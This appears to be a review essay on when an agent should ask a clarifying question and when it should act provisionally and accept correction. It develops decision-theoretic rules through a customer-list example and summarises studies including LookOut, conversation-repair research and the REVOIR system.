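# Clarifying a Request First or Acting Provisionally and Correcting Later

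## The choice an agent faces when a request is unclear

When an agent does not fully understand a request, it can clarify first or act provisionally. The agent may be a person, such as a secretary or a contractor, or a computer program, and the principal is the person or organisation it acts for. An agent that clarifies first asks the principal what the request means before doing any work that depends on the answer. An agent that acts provisionally starts on its best guess, keeps the work open to revision and shows it to the principal, who can then correct the guess. People have always faced this choice, and software designers were working on it by the late 1990s. It has become more pressing now that programs built on language models send email, edit databases and run commands on live servers.

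Suppose a firm's assistant, a program with access to the mail and the customer database, receives this message: "Tidy our customer list and invite them to the March event." The list holds 1,200 customers, 400 of whom have bought something in the past year. "Them" may mean all 1,200 or only the 400 active customers, since some people would take tidying the list to include removing inactive customers. Both readings are plausible, and how much a wrong guess matters depends on the step. Filtering a copy of the list is reversible, because the assistant can discard the copy. Sending the invitations is compensable, because the firm can't recall 800 emails to lapsed customers but can repair most of the harm, at some expense, by apologizing or booking a larger room. Deleting the lapsed customers' records is irreversible if the firm has no backup.

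A request like this is underspecified, meaning that it fits several goals that call for different actions. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) includes context in the definition, so the same sentence can be unclear in one setting and clear in another. If the firm has sent every past invitation to the full list, for example, the assistant has little reason for doubt. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, look for missing information about three things: which operation the principal wants, on which object, and how far the operation may go. The message about the customer list leaves all three open. "Tidy" could mean correcting addresses or removing people, "them" could refer to either of two things, and the message doesn't specify how drastic the tidying may be.

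### Four courses of action

The assistant can ask "All customers, or only the active ones?" and wait. This is safe, but it interrupts the principal, and the firm loses a day if the reply doesn't come until the next morning.

When a request is unclear, an agent can act as if it were sure. This is quick and gives the best outcome when the guess is right, but the guess can be wrong. Ji and colleagues gave coding agents routine maintenance jobs, such as deleting stale branches from a code repository, with all confirmation steps switched off. When the instruction named its target exactly, agents did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs in which they acted. When the instruction used a phrase like "the old one" and several objects fitted it, the share fell to 8.6%. The benchmark accepts only one correct action per task, so some defensible choices will have counted as errors, but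 the marking was just as strict for the clear instructions.

The assistant can act provisionally. It filters a copy of the list, drafts the invitation, and sends the principal the 400 names, explaining that it took "them" to mean customers who bought something in the past year and that it has not sent any invitations.

The agent can also ask and keep working while it waits for an answer. It merges duplicate entries and fixes misspelt addresses, which the firm probably wants whatever it meant by "them", but holds the invitations until the answer comes.

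Provisional action is easy to confuse with a silent guess because the assistant may do the same work in both cases, filtering the list down to 400 names. But with a silent guess, the principal never sees the assumption and may learn of it only when an old customer calls to ask why no invitation came. Language models often guess silently. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) reports that models often commit to one interpretation and give confidently wrong answers. When the researchers tried to fix this by prompting alone, the models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing detail. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which agents tended to make up missing inputs to a software tool.

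*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest count of how agents respond to unclear requests. It covers deep research agents, which search the web over many steps and write a long report with citations. The researchers removed or blurred details in complete research questions, then recorded whether the agents asked about the gap, stated an assumption and went on, or showed no sign of noticing. Showing no sign of noticing was the most common response for all three agents, and no agent asked in more than 18.1% of its runs in any condition. One question concerned an inhaled drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of surgery, the answer shifted towards bleeding in the lungs, and its score against the original question dropped from 0.83 to 0.42. Citations stayed about as accurate as before, which makes this sort of error hard for the principal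 to spot.

Wen and colleagues also found that, in three of four conditions, the runs in which an agent stated its assumption lost more quality than the runs in which it noticed nothing. This may not count against provisional action. They suspect that the agents stated assumptions mainly where the gap was serious, which seems likely. More importantly, each run ended with the report, so nobody could read the assumption and object. A stated assumption is only half of a provisional action. The experiment could not test the other half, the correction, which is a message or act by which the principal shows that the guess was wrong. For example, a principal who opens the filtered copy and pastes 800 names back in has made a correction, even without writing a reply.

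An agent that shows a confirmation prompt, such as "Send invitation to 1,200 recipients? Yes / No", has already settled on one reading and is seeking permission to act on it. An attentive principal may catch the mistake from the number, but the prompt does not mention that another reading exists. Principals also become less attentive over time. Ji and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 93% of permission prompts. Many of those approvals were no doubt correct, but a principal who approves that often is probably not reading closely. A clarifying question shows the principal the alternatives. Microsoft's *Pattern 10A*, guidance for interface designers, recommends "Did you mean…?" or a short menu of probable readings, and advises not interrupting the user when the system's confidence is high enough.

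### Several goals at once

An agent can keep several possible goals in mind and give each a probability, instead of committing to one reading of the request. For example, it might give 55% to "all customers", 35% to "those who bought in the past year" and 10% to "something I have not thought of". New evidence raises the probability of goals that would have made it likely and lowers the probability of goals that would have made it surprising.

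An agent can find some evidence of what a request means without asking the principal. If the assistant looks at a calendar and sees that the firm has booked a room with 450 seats, "all customers" becomes a much less likely reading. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who wants top papers by "Peter Clark", a name that many authors share. The agent could ask which one, or it could choose the Peter Clark who works in the user's discipline or the one the user has cited before.

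The answer to a question changes the weights. "Only the active ones" reduces the weight on "all customers" to nearly zero. The principal's reaction to partial work also changes the weights, and sometimes it tells the assistant more than an answer would. Suppose the principal reads the 400 names and replies, "Where's Hartmann? They've been with us for twenty years." That rules out "bought in the past year" but adds little weight to "all customers". It points to a goal from the leftover 10%, perhaps everyone with whom the firm still has a relationship. If the assistant had asked the principal to choose between all customers and active ones, the principal would have said "active", and the assistant would have continued with the wrong definition of the word.

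Reactions can be hard to interpret. "Looks fine" may mean that the principal checked the names or only glanced at the first ten. A direct question at least requires the principal to address the point. One way to compare questions and reactions is by how much each narrows the possible meanings of the request. Li and colleagues score a question by how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed language model assigns to the correct answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) likewise chooses questions by the information they are expected to provide. A principal's comment on a draft could be scored in the same way.

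An agent can avoid guessing about a form with five fields by writing down every possible goal and asking about each, but the customer list leaves too much open for this. The assistant would have to ask whether "active" means bought, replied or logged in, whether two people at the same company count as duplicates, who signs the invitation, and whether invitees may bring a guest. Ten such points with two answers each already give 1,024 combinations. The assistant also has to think of the points itself, and it cannot ask about any that it misses.

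Ji and colleagues found that agents asked more often as the target grew less certain, because they could see the candidates and name them. But when the purpose became less clear, the share of runs that ended in a question rose only up to a point. With Claude Code running the small model Haiku 4.5, it went from 30.2% to 63.1%, then fell to 49.6% at the vaguest level. Their explanation for the drop is that a very vague purpose gives the agent nothing concrete to ask about.

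Asking more questions does not reliably improve results. *Asking What Matters* (2026) tested clarifying questions on software tasks with a simulated user and found that results often levelled off or got worse as the agent asked more, partly because the extra answers filled its context with irrelevant or unusable material. A model trained to ask only relevant, answerable questions matched GPT-5's performance while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

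The principal may also not yet know the answers to the agent's clarifying questions. Before their experiment, Wen and colleagues collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent, and picked out those in which the researcher had reworded the question after seeing a disappointing answer. In 176 of 203 such cases, the final question contained information that the first had lacked. The sample is tiny and excludes every question that worked the first time, so it cannot show how common the problem is. The researchers added details after seeing a wrong answer, but the logs don't show whether they could have supplied them beforehand if the agent had asked.

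### Origins in interface design and in conversation

The idea of treating this choice as a calculation goes back to 1999, when Horvitz tried to settle a dispute between designers who wanted programs that act for the user and those who wanted better tools that leave the user in charge. His paper, *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, concerns interfaces in which either the user or the program can take the next step. His test case was LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's Outlook that read each email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. He trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar.

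LookOut then compared the expected utility of doing nothing, asking and acting (how good each would be on average, given the uncertainty). Acting is best if the user wants an appointment and usually worst if not, while asking falls in between either way. So the program did nothing when the probability that the user wanted an appointment was low, asked when it was middling and acted when it was high. The cut-off points depended on the circumstances. For example, an unwanted calendar window bothers someone more when they are absorbed in other work, so LookOut should be surer before it opens one.

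LookOut acted provisionally. It filled in the appointment form and displayed its guesses, which the user could edit before saving. If it could not work out the hour, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user, in line with Horvitz's principle of "doing less" but doing it correctly. A wrong guess does less harm when the user can edit it, and in Horvitz's scheme this lowers the probability at which acting becomes worthwhile. But Horvitz did not consider asking a question while the work goes on. LookOut also had only to judge whether the user wanted to schedule, a yes-or-no question that is much easier than working out what somebody means by "tidy".

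Researchers had by then spent two decades studying how people handle the same problem in conversation. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) define grounding as the joint process by which people come to believe that they have understood each other "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". The criterion depends on the purpose, so a listener is content with the gist of a story but will repeat a telephone number back digit by digit. Much of the evidence of understanding takes no extra effort, since a reply shows how the listener took the previous remark. Speakers also act provisionally. When they are unsure of a name, they say it with a questioning tone and let the other person correct it, because saying something imperfect and getting help often takes less joint effort than working out the perfect phrase alone. Clark and Brennan add that this depends on the medium.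 A repair takes a second or two face to face, but it takes much more time and effort by letter or email, so people take more care before they send.

*The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977) describes how people repair trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. A listener who has not followed nearly always raises it in the next turn, with "Who?", "The what?" or "You mean" and a guess. The last form is an everyday clarifying question. Even between people, such questions lengthen the exchange, because a repair that the listener starts usually takes several turns, while speakers who catch their own slips mostly fix them within the same turn.

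Sometimes the listener doesn't notice that a request is unclear. Schegloff (1992), in *Repair after Next Turn*, gives a case from a civil defence headquarters, where a press officer asked the chief engineer which ones were closed and which were open. The engineer began pointing out shelters. "I don't mean on the shelters, I mean on the roads," said the press officer, and the engineer started again with the roads. The engineer hadn't asked what the question meant because it seemed clear, and the misreading showed only in the attempt to answer. Schegloff lists pronouns among the usual sources of such trouble, so the assistant's difficulty with "them" is a common one. In his account, the speaker's turn after the reply is the last regular opportunity in conversation to catch a misunderstanding.

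Bansal and colleagues describe an agent that mistakes a business trip for a holiday and books scenic flights with several layovers and a resort far from the meeting. If the agent had shown the traveller the itinerary first, the traveller could have corrected the mistake in one sentence. Once the agent has paid for the flights, correcting it also means paying a cancellation fee, if the airline allows cancellation at all.

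## When asking first beats acting and being corrected

A question is worth asking when the expected improvement from its answer, which decision theorists call the value of information, outweighs the time and effort of asking. A principal who objects after seeing the agent's work provides much the same information, but later and with a different amount of time and effort. An agent that can count on being corrected therefore has less reason to ask. How much less depends mainly on whether the principal will notice a mistake.

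### What an answer is worth

Suppose the assistant with the customer list has seen the booking for the 450-seat room and now thinks there is a 70% chance that the principal meant "active customers" and a 30% chance that the principal meant "all customers". Let one unit be the effort the principal spends answering one short question. Inviting the right people brings 10 units of benefit, and inviting the wrong people does 10 units of harm. If the assistant invites the active customers without asking, and nobody catches a mistake, the expected result is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. If the assistant knew which group the principal meant, the result would be 10. Asking therefore raises the expected result by 6 units and takes 1 unit of the principal's effort.

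Expected regret gives the same figure. Regret is the gap between what an action achieves and what the best action would have achieved. If the principal meant everyone, inviting only the active customers produces −10 where 10 was possible, a regret of 20. If the principal meant the active customers, there is no regret. Weighting each regret by its probability gives an expected regret of 0.3 × 20 = 6. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Act or Clarify?* that the expected regret of the best available action always equals the value of perfect information, and they use this quantity to predict when people ask questions.

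Most answers fall short of perfect information. To value one of these, the agent goes through the possible replies, works out how likely each is and how it would change the agent's beliefs, and finds what the best action would then be worth. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write this as

value of a question = Σ P(reply) × V(beliefs after that reply) − V(beliefs now)

where V is the expected worth of the best action under the given beliefs. They take the idea from Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). Their agent subtracts the cost of asking, picks the question with the highest net value, and acts once no question has a positive one.

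An answer is useful only if it could change what the assistant does. For example, the assistant might ask whether the principal is leaving lapsed customers off a guest list because of the room's size or the catering bill. The answer would reveal the principal's reasons, but the list would be the same either way.

In theory, if asking takes no time or other resources, an answer can't lower the expected result, because the agent can ignore it. But language models don't always manage to ignore unhelpful answers, and the software agents in *Asking What Matters* sometimes did worse as they received more answers.

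### A rule for one question

The figure of 6 applies when nobody catches a mistake. If the principal would see the list and could object when the assistant acts provisionally, and if one question would settle what the principal means, the choice between asking first and acting provisionally depends on eight quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | chance that the guess is right | 0.7 |
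| c | cost of the question | 1 |
| V | value of a right result | 10 |
| L | loss from an error that nobody notices | 10 |
| d | chance that the principal notices an error | 1 or 0.8 |
| k | cost of making the correction | 1 |
| r | cost of redoing the work | 1 |
| v | cost of reviewing the attempt | 0 |

Asking gives V − c, since the agent pays for the question and then gets the job right. Acting can turn out in three ways. The guess is right, with probability p, and the result is V. Or it is wrong and the principal notices, and the result is V − k − r. Or it is wrong and the principal doesn't notice, and the result is −L. The principal pays v for the review in every case. Acting is therefore worth

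pV + (1−p)[d(V − k − r) − (1−d)L] − v

Both courses fall short of V, and it's easier to compare the shortfalls. Asking falls short by c. Acting falls short by k + r after a noticed error, by V + L after an unnoticed one, and by v in any case. So the agent should ask if

c < (1−p)[d(k+r) + (1−d)(V+L)] + v

If the principal notices every error (d = 1), acting is worth 9.4 and asking is worth 9, so the assistant should act. If the principal notices four errors in five (d = 0.8), acting is worth 8.32 and asking is still worth 9, so the assistant should ask. Acting and asking are worth the same when d is about 0.93. This small change in attention matters because an unnoticed error loses ten times as many units as a noticed one. At d = 0.8 the assistant makes an unnoticed error only 6% of the time, but those cases account for 1.2 of the 1.68 units that acting loses.

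Horvitz's scheme already implied that an agent can act on a less certain guess when the user can fix the result. The rule shows how much less certain the guess can be, given the penalties assumed in this example.

| Chance that the principal notices an error | How sure the agent must be before acting |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 90% | 74% |
| 80% | 82% |
| 50% | 91% |
| 0% | 95% |

The bottom row is the silent guess, where d = 0 and v = 0. The right-hand side of the rule then reduces to (1−p)(V+L), which is the expected regret of 6 from before. In the top row, the principal is certain to catch every error in time, so the stakes, V and L, drop out and the agent only has to compare the burden of a question with the burden of a repair. If a correction also takes the principal as much effort as an answer, the assistant in the example should act whenever redoing the work is less than about 2.3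 times as burdensome as a question. This holds only when d is exactly 1. If V and L rise from 10 to 1,000, the principal has to catch more than 99.9% of errors before acting is the better choice.

The rule assumes that one question settles the matter. If the answer helps only some of the time, the right-hand side has to be multiplied by the chance that it helps. At d = 0.8, that chance must be at least 60% for the question to be worth asking. In the Hartmann example, the principal would have answered "active" and only later noticed that Hartmann was missing from the list, so the answer would not have settled what the principal wanted.

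The review cost v appears only on the acting side, which assumes the principal would not otherwise have checked the list. If the principal would check it anyway, v applies to both options and cancels. In the example with d = 1, v = 0.4 is enough to make asking as good as acting. Reading all 400 names takes longer than glancing at the first ten but catches more, so the principal can also trade v against d. An agent can improve both by stating its assumption at the top, so that the principal has only one sentence to check.

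The rule counts only k + r against a noticed error, so r must include any harm that remains after the repair. If the harm can't be repaired, r is nearly as large as V + L, and it hardly matters whether the principal notices the error. The term c must also include any time the agent spends waiting for the reply.

The agent also has to estimate p, and it may be overconfident. If an assistant estimates that it is 90% likely to be right when it is right only 70% of the time, then at d = 0.8 it will calculate that acting loses 0.56 units and go ahead, although the true loss is 1.68 units. Also, p and d are not really independent, because a plausible mistake is both easier to make and harder to spot.

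### When people ask

Tsvilodub and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether people weigh questions this way. In the first, 125 people read short scenes, such as one in which a customer asks a bartender, "What drinks do you have?" Participants chose the bartender's reply: list every drink, name only the cocktails, name only the soft drinks, or ask what sort of drink the customer wanted. The researchers varied the number of drinks (four or eight) and how predictable the customers were. In some scenes customers were equally likely to want either sort of drink, and in others they nearly always wanted the same sort.

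With eight drinks, people asked more often when they didn't know what the customer wanted. With four, uncertainty made no clear difference to how often they asked. They listed all four drinks instead, which is safe whatever the customer wants and takes little effort when the list is short.

The researchers' model explains this with expected regret. A partial list earns 1 if it matches the customer's wish and 0 if not, while the full list earns 1 minus the effort of reciting it. The expected regret of the best reply is therefore the chance of guessing wrong or the effort of the full list, whichever is smaller. With the average values that the researchers fitted to the data, expected regret for the long list is 0.17 when the customer is predictable and 0.32 when not. For the short list it is 0.11 in both cases. In the model, the probability of asking rises smoothly with expected regret. The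 model fitted the answers better than versions that left out either uncertainty or effort, and it reproduced the rate of questions well. It did not capture a pattern in the other replies, in which unsure participants tended to name whichever sort of drink the scene had mentioned last.

In the second experiment, 120 people imagined receiving an instruction. In one scene, a friend in a small kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets said, "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" In higher-stakes scenes, a mistake meant, for example, breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to take each of several actions.

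The results only partly fit the idea of a careful trade-off. Going from no uncertainty to a little raised the rating for asking by about 20 points, but going from a little to a lot raised it by only 0.03. Higher stakes raised it by only 4.5 points. As uncertainty rose, the ratings for simply acting fell by 26 points and then by another 8, though part of that may come from the design, since someone willing to open any cabinet has to divide the likelihood among more of them.

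A flat response to extra uncertainty doesn't by itself contradict the rule. With two cabinets the chance of a wrong guess is already one half, and asking a friend takes almost no effort, so asking is already the better choice and a third cabinet doesn't change that. The same reasoning could explain the small effect of the stakes. But the participants presumably differed in how much they minded asking, so the average tendency to ask should have risen gradually as more of them crossed their own thresholds. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that people decide in two stages, first whether they know enough to act, then which action is best. They did not fit their model to this experiment because they had no common scale for comparing a wasted minute with a destroyed door. Neither experiment varied the effort of asking, and in neither could the other person step in and correct a mistake, so the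 results bear only on the bottom row of the table above.

### Asking until the agent is sure enough

Many systems follow a simpler rule and keep asking until their confidence in the best guess passes some level, such as 90%. This rule ignores the stakes. Dong and colleagues illustrate the problem with two guessing games that have the same cost of 0.05 per question. The agent's reward is 1 for identifying an animal in one game and 10 for diagnosing a patient in the other.

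In the patient's case, the agent with a 90% threshold stopped after nine questions and wrongly diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome. The agent that calculated the value of information valued the next question at 0.70, fourteen times the penalty for asking it. It continued to the thirteenth question, by which time its diagnosis had changed to constipation. In the animal game, the value-of-information agent stopped after eight questions because another was no longer worth the penalty. It correctly answered "alpaca", though it was only 55% confident. The agent with the threshold asked nine more questions and gave the same answer. These are single games chosen to illustrate the point, but they show that a fixed threshold can make an agent stop too early or too late.

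The researchers also tested the method at scale on both games, on choosing flights for a traveller with unstated preferences, and on shopping from requests with the details removed. By their count, it matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they had tuned the alternatives to each task and question penalty by trying many settings. With GPT-4.1 on the two guessing games and a penalty of 0.05 per question, the method scored 9.07, compared with 8.30 for the best fixed number of questions and 7.84 for the best confidence threshold. But when the penalty was close to zero, always asking the maximum number of questions scored slightly higher than the method, at 14.40 against 14.14.

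The method did worst when the penalty for asking was high. At a penalty of 0.20 per question, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 0.96 points by following it and would have scored 0 by asking nothing. With accurate estimates, the method should on average do at least as well as asking nothing, since the agent asks only when it expects a net gain. Unless this was bad luck, the model must have overestimated how much the answers would help. Dong and colleagues did find that the models' stated probabilities were less reliable for diagnoses than for animals.

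Another common approach scores a question by how much uncertainty it removes. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* does this, but its agent first tries a software tool and asks only if that attempt fails for lack of information. Scoring questions this way works well when any information about the goal improves the work, but less well when the agent can't use what it learns, as Grand, Pepe and colleagues found with a version of the board game Battleship.

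*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 42 people played 126 games in pairs. One player, the captain, hunts for hidden ships on an 8 × 8 board. On each turn, the captain either shoots at a square or asks the other player, who can see the ships, a yes-or-no question. The captain has 40 shots and 15 questions. The captain is uncertain about the board, not about what someone wants, but faces the same choice between finding out more and acting.

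Grand and colleagues gave language models a procedure for playing captain. The program samples many boards that fit everything seen so far and weights them by how well they fit the answers, allowing for a 10% chance that any answer is wrong. It compares the chance of a hit now with the expected chance after the best question, discounted by 5% because a later shot is worth slightly less. The captain asks if a question would raise the chance from 50% to 60%, since the discounted chance is 57%, but shoots if it would raise the chance from 90% to 93%, since the discounted chance is 88%.

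People and GPT-5 asked about 8 of their 15 questions, several early, and saved the rest for later turns. Llama 4 Scout, a weaker model, asked nearly all 15 at the start, and the procedure made it spread them out. Choosing more informative questions alone raised the weaker models' targeting score, which runs from 0 to 1, by less than 0.03. When the program also chose the shots and decided when to ask, Llama 4 Scout's score rose from 0.37 to 0.76, above GPT-5's 0.72. So the weaker models had been getting useful answers but not using them well. GPT-5 gained little from better questions or shots, and a stronger model may already do something like this itself.

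The Battleship procedure's comparison counts only the chance of a hit, so it leaves out one benefit of acting. A miss still shows the captain that a square is empty. An agent that acts on an unclear request can also learn from its mistakes if the principal responds to them.

### REVOIR: counting the correction in advance

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built REVOIR, a system that counts the correction an action may prompt as part of that action's value. It models the conversation as an assistance game, in which the agent shares the user's goal but does not know what it is.

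The answer to "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" depends on the version. Edmund Gwenn played him in the 1947 film and Richard Attenborough in the 1994 remake, and there are also television versions. REVOIR first has a language model list five things the user might mean and score each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. It then rescales the scores to add up to one and treats them as probabilities. After each reply, it can drop or replace some of the five, and it scores them all again.

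REVOIR then estimates the value of acting. The model drafts an answer and rates it from 0 to 1 against each possible meaning, and REVOIR averages the ratings, weighted by the probability of each meaning. To estimate the value of a question, it simulates how a user with each of the five meanings would reply, updates the probabilities, drafts the answer it would give next and rates that answer. It does this for five candidate questions and keeps the best. It subtracts a penalty from each total for the words the user would have to read and write.

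If the user can object to an answer, REVOIR adds one more term. It imagines the correction that a user with each meaning would send, and rates the second answer it would then give. The value of acting becomes

value of first answer + chance of a correction × (value of second answer − cost of the correction)

REVOIR asks a question only if asking is worth more than answering immediately. Suppose it estimates a 70% chance that the user means the 1947 film and a 30% chance that they mean the remake. A right answer is worth 1, a wrong one 0, and a question or correction subtracts 0.1. Asking is then worth 0.9. If the user can't correct the first answer, answering immediately is worth 0.7, so REVOIR asks. If the user can correct it, answering immediately is worth 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97, so REVOIR answers.

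To reduce computation, REVOIR sets the chance of a correction to one minus the probability of the most likely meaning. This is the same as setting d = 1 in the rule for one question, so it assumes the user objects to every wrong answer.

The first test used ambiguous questions like the one about Santa. One language model played the user, and another graded the final answer from 0 to 1. The agent's first answer was final in one version of the test, while the user could correct it up to five times in the other. The researchers also varied how many words the user would read and write per message before REVOIR applied any penalty. The averages per conversation with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, were as follows.

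| Free words per message (read / written) | Questions when the answer is final | Questions when the user can correct | Corrections | Questions and corrections together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 50 | 1.94 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 2.24 |
| 250 / 125 | 4.43 | 2.23 | 1.32 | 3.54 |
| 400 / 200 | 5.57 | 2.58 | 1.27 | 3.85 |

When the user could correct an answer, REVOIR asked about half as many questions at every setting. The user's total effort, including corrections, also fell at every setting except the smallest, where it rose from 1.94 to 2.24. Answer scores rose slightly, from 0.54–0.55 to 0.56–0.57. For comparison, answering without asking any questions scores 0.49, and a model that has seen the correct answer scores 0.62.

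None of the other methods reduced the user's total effort when corrections became possible. An agent that asked until its uncertainty fell below a set level went from 3.9 questions to 9.9 questions plus 2 corrections, and its answers were worse than REVOIR's. The researchers also ran an otherwise identical version of REVOIR that valued questions by the uncertainty they removed. At the largest word allowance, it went from 9.1 questions to 10.2 questions and corrections combined. They show that this version is a special case of their method in which the agent is rewarded for being sure of the user's meaning and not for giving a good answer, so it will keep asking long after its answers have stopped improving.

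Ordinary prompting needed more questions and corrections to reach similar quality. When the user could make corrections, an agent that reasoned in words before each step scored 0.57 with 5.1 questions and corrections, and REVOIR could match that score with 2.7. More reasoning didn't close the gap. GPT-5.4 mini asked very few questions at its higher reasoning settings, and seems to have spent the extra reasoning on composing an answer without considering whether it had understood the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely asked under any method, and almost stopped asking when corrections were possible. The rule also recommends asking less in that case, but a model that seldom asks anyway may not have weighed whether to ask.

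### Doubts about the results

REVOIR looks one step ahead, like the procedures of Dong and Grand. It values a question as if the agent had to act right after the reply, so it can miss a question that is useful only in combination with another. Suppose a user wants a shirt in one of four sizes and one of four colours. The right shirt is worth 10, a wrong one does 10 units of harm, and buying nothing is worth 0. Once the agent knows the size, it still has only a one in four chance of getting the colour right, so it would still buy nothing, and the size question alone is worth nothing. The same is true of the colour question, so the agent asks neither, although the two answers together are worth 10. Asking about both in one message avoids the problem here. Planning further ahead is very hard to compute, and Grand and colleagues found that a single step was enough to play well.

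The simulated users are a bigger worry, because the choice in the rule depends on d. In the test with corrections, the simulated user compares each answer with the intended meaning and explains what was wrong, without getting bored or being fooled by a plausible mistake. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked nine people to read logged conversations and judge whether the last answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulator on 72 of 89 answers, but the simulator had accepted 7 of the 15 that people rejected. It had also rejected 10 of the 74 that people accepted, mostly because an answer that looked fine conflicted with the meaning the simulator had been given. In those cases, a real user might have been satisfied with the wrong fact. Fifteen rejections are too few to estimate a reliable rate, but they don't support treating d as 1.

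The researchers did test a less helpful user, who met a fifth of the agent's turns with remarks like "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR still performed well. On the small Llama model with corrections allowed, its answers scored within 0.004 of those from the version that only reduces uncertainty, and it asked about half as many questions. But d falls when users accept wrong answers without noticing, not when they decline to answer questions. REVOIR also doesn't penalize messages within the word allowance, however many there are, so it ignores the burden of the interruption itself.

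When allowed to reason, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered the Santa question by listing the actors from five versions of the story. For this model, direct answers in this style scored higher than any method that involved the user, including asking first and waiting for a correction. The grader did not mark answers down for length, which partly explains the result, but the bartender with four drinks also had a good reason to cover several possibilities at once.

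In the second test of REVOIR, the agent made breakfast in a simulated kitchen for someone with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score was the share of those preferences that the finished meal met. All the agents ran on Llama 3.1 70B, and REVOIR had the preferences of some other users as examples.

| Method | Preferences met, new users | Questions |
|---|---|---|
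| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| Trained to ask | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always asks | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR with examples | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Knows the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

REVOIR asked 2 questions and outperformed an agent that asked 22, but its rule for when to ask may explain only part of that result. Its best version kept a separate probability for each preference. When it had no examples and tracked whole sets of preferences instead, it met 33% to 36% of new users' preferences, no better than ordinary prompting at 36.8%, and it asked about as many questions. Most of the difference there came from how it represented its beliefs about users' preferences.

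The kitchen test also does not measure the value of corrections, because the user could not make any. REVOIR had to ask all its questions first and then carry out a complete plan, while the agents it was compared with could ask questions during cooking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues regard this as a handicap for REVOIR, and it did limit REVOIR's information, since an agent that has already looked in the fridge knows better what to ask. It also meant that REVOIR could not pour the milk, see the user's reaction and start again with oat milk.

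## Partial work that suits every goal or reveals the right one

An assistant that doesn't yet know what a request means can still do useful work. Some steps are the same whatever the principal wants, so the assistant can take them before it finds out. Other steps are guesses, but the principal's reaction to them shows which goal is right. The assistant needs a separate test for each kind of step, because it usually can't learn which goal the principal has from a step that suits every goal.

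### Work that every goal needs

To test whether a step suits every goal, the agent checks, for each goal it considers possible, whether it would take the same step in the same form if it knew that goal was right. If it would for every goal, the step has zero expected regret, and the agent loses nothing by taking it before asking, as long as it can still ask before it reaches a step on which the goals differ.

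Writing the invitation to the March event passes this test, since the date and programme are the same for every guest. Merging duplicates passes when two entries have the same name and email address, but not when they belong to two people at one company, because the request leaves open whether those count as duplicates. Correcting the addresses of the 800 lapsed customers may be wasted if the principal wants them off the list, so the assistant should start with the 400 active customers.

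Sending some of the invitations nearly passes the test too. The 400 active customers are guests whether "them" means everyone or only the active ones, so the assistant could invite those 400 today and ask only about the other 800. But the assistant also set aside some weight for goals it hasn't thought of, and the test has to cover those too. The principal might want to leave out a customer who bought something last spring and has since sued the firm. The assistant can't check a step against goals it hasn't imagined, so it should trust the test more for a draft, which it can take back, than for 400 emails.

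An agent that can't list a person's possible goals can try to widen the person's options instead of guessing what they want. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) trained agents to do this, using a measure of how much control a person has over their surroundings. In their example, a robot that tries to infer the person's goal opens door B, which is the wrong one. A robot that tries to widen the person's options opens B and C. It leaves door A shut because the person can't fit through it, and door D because it leads to the same place as C. With the customer list, the assistant could similarly add a column with the date of each customer's last purchase. The principal can then pick any cut-off, because the assistant hasn't removed anyone. Somebody still has to choose the cut-off, though, and an assistant that only kept options open would never send an invitation.

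### Steps that show which goal is right

A step reveals the goal if the principal would react to it differently under different goals. The agent can test this by writing down the reaction it expects under each goal. The filtered list would reveal the goal, because a principal who meant "active customers" would accept it and one who meant "all customers" would probably object. Corrected addresses would not, because the principal would be pleased with them under either goal.

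Suppose the assistant again assigns a 70% probability to "active customers" and 30% to "all customers", and sends the principal the 400 names. A principal who meant active customers won't object, while one who meant all customers will object four times in five. If the principal doesn't object, the probability of "active customers" rises to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2), or 92%. The assistant has learned a lot without the principal typing anything, but it shouldn't send the invitations yet, because at the stakes assumed earlier it should be 95% sure before taking a step that nobody will check.

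The 92% also depends on the principal having opened the message. If there is an even chance they didn't, silence becomes likely under both goals, and the weight on "active customers" rises only to about 80%. A reply of "looks fine" would at least show that the principal opened it.

What people leave unchanged, including a draft they don't comment on, can be evidence of what they want. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, discussed such evidence in an interview on the podcast TalkRL. A robot that finds an unbroken vase on a table can infer that people want it whole, because vases are easy to knock over and hard to mend, so somebody must have been careful. The robot can infer this only if it knows how vases behave.

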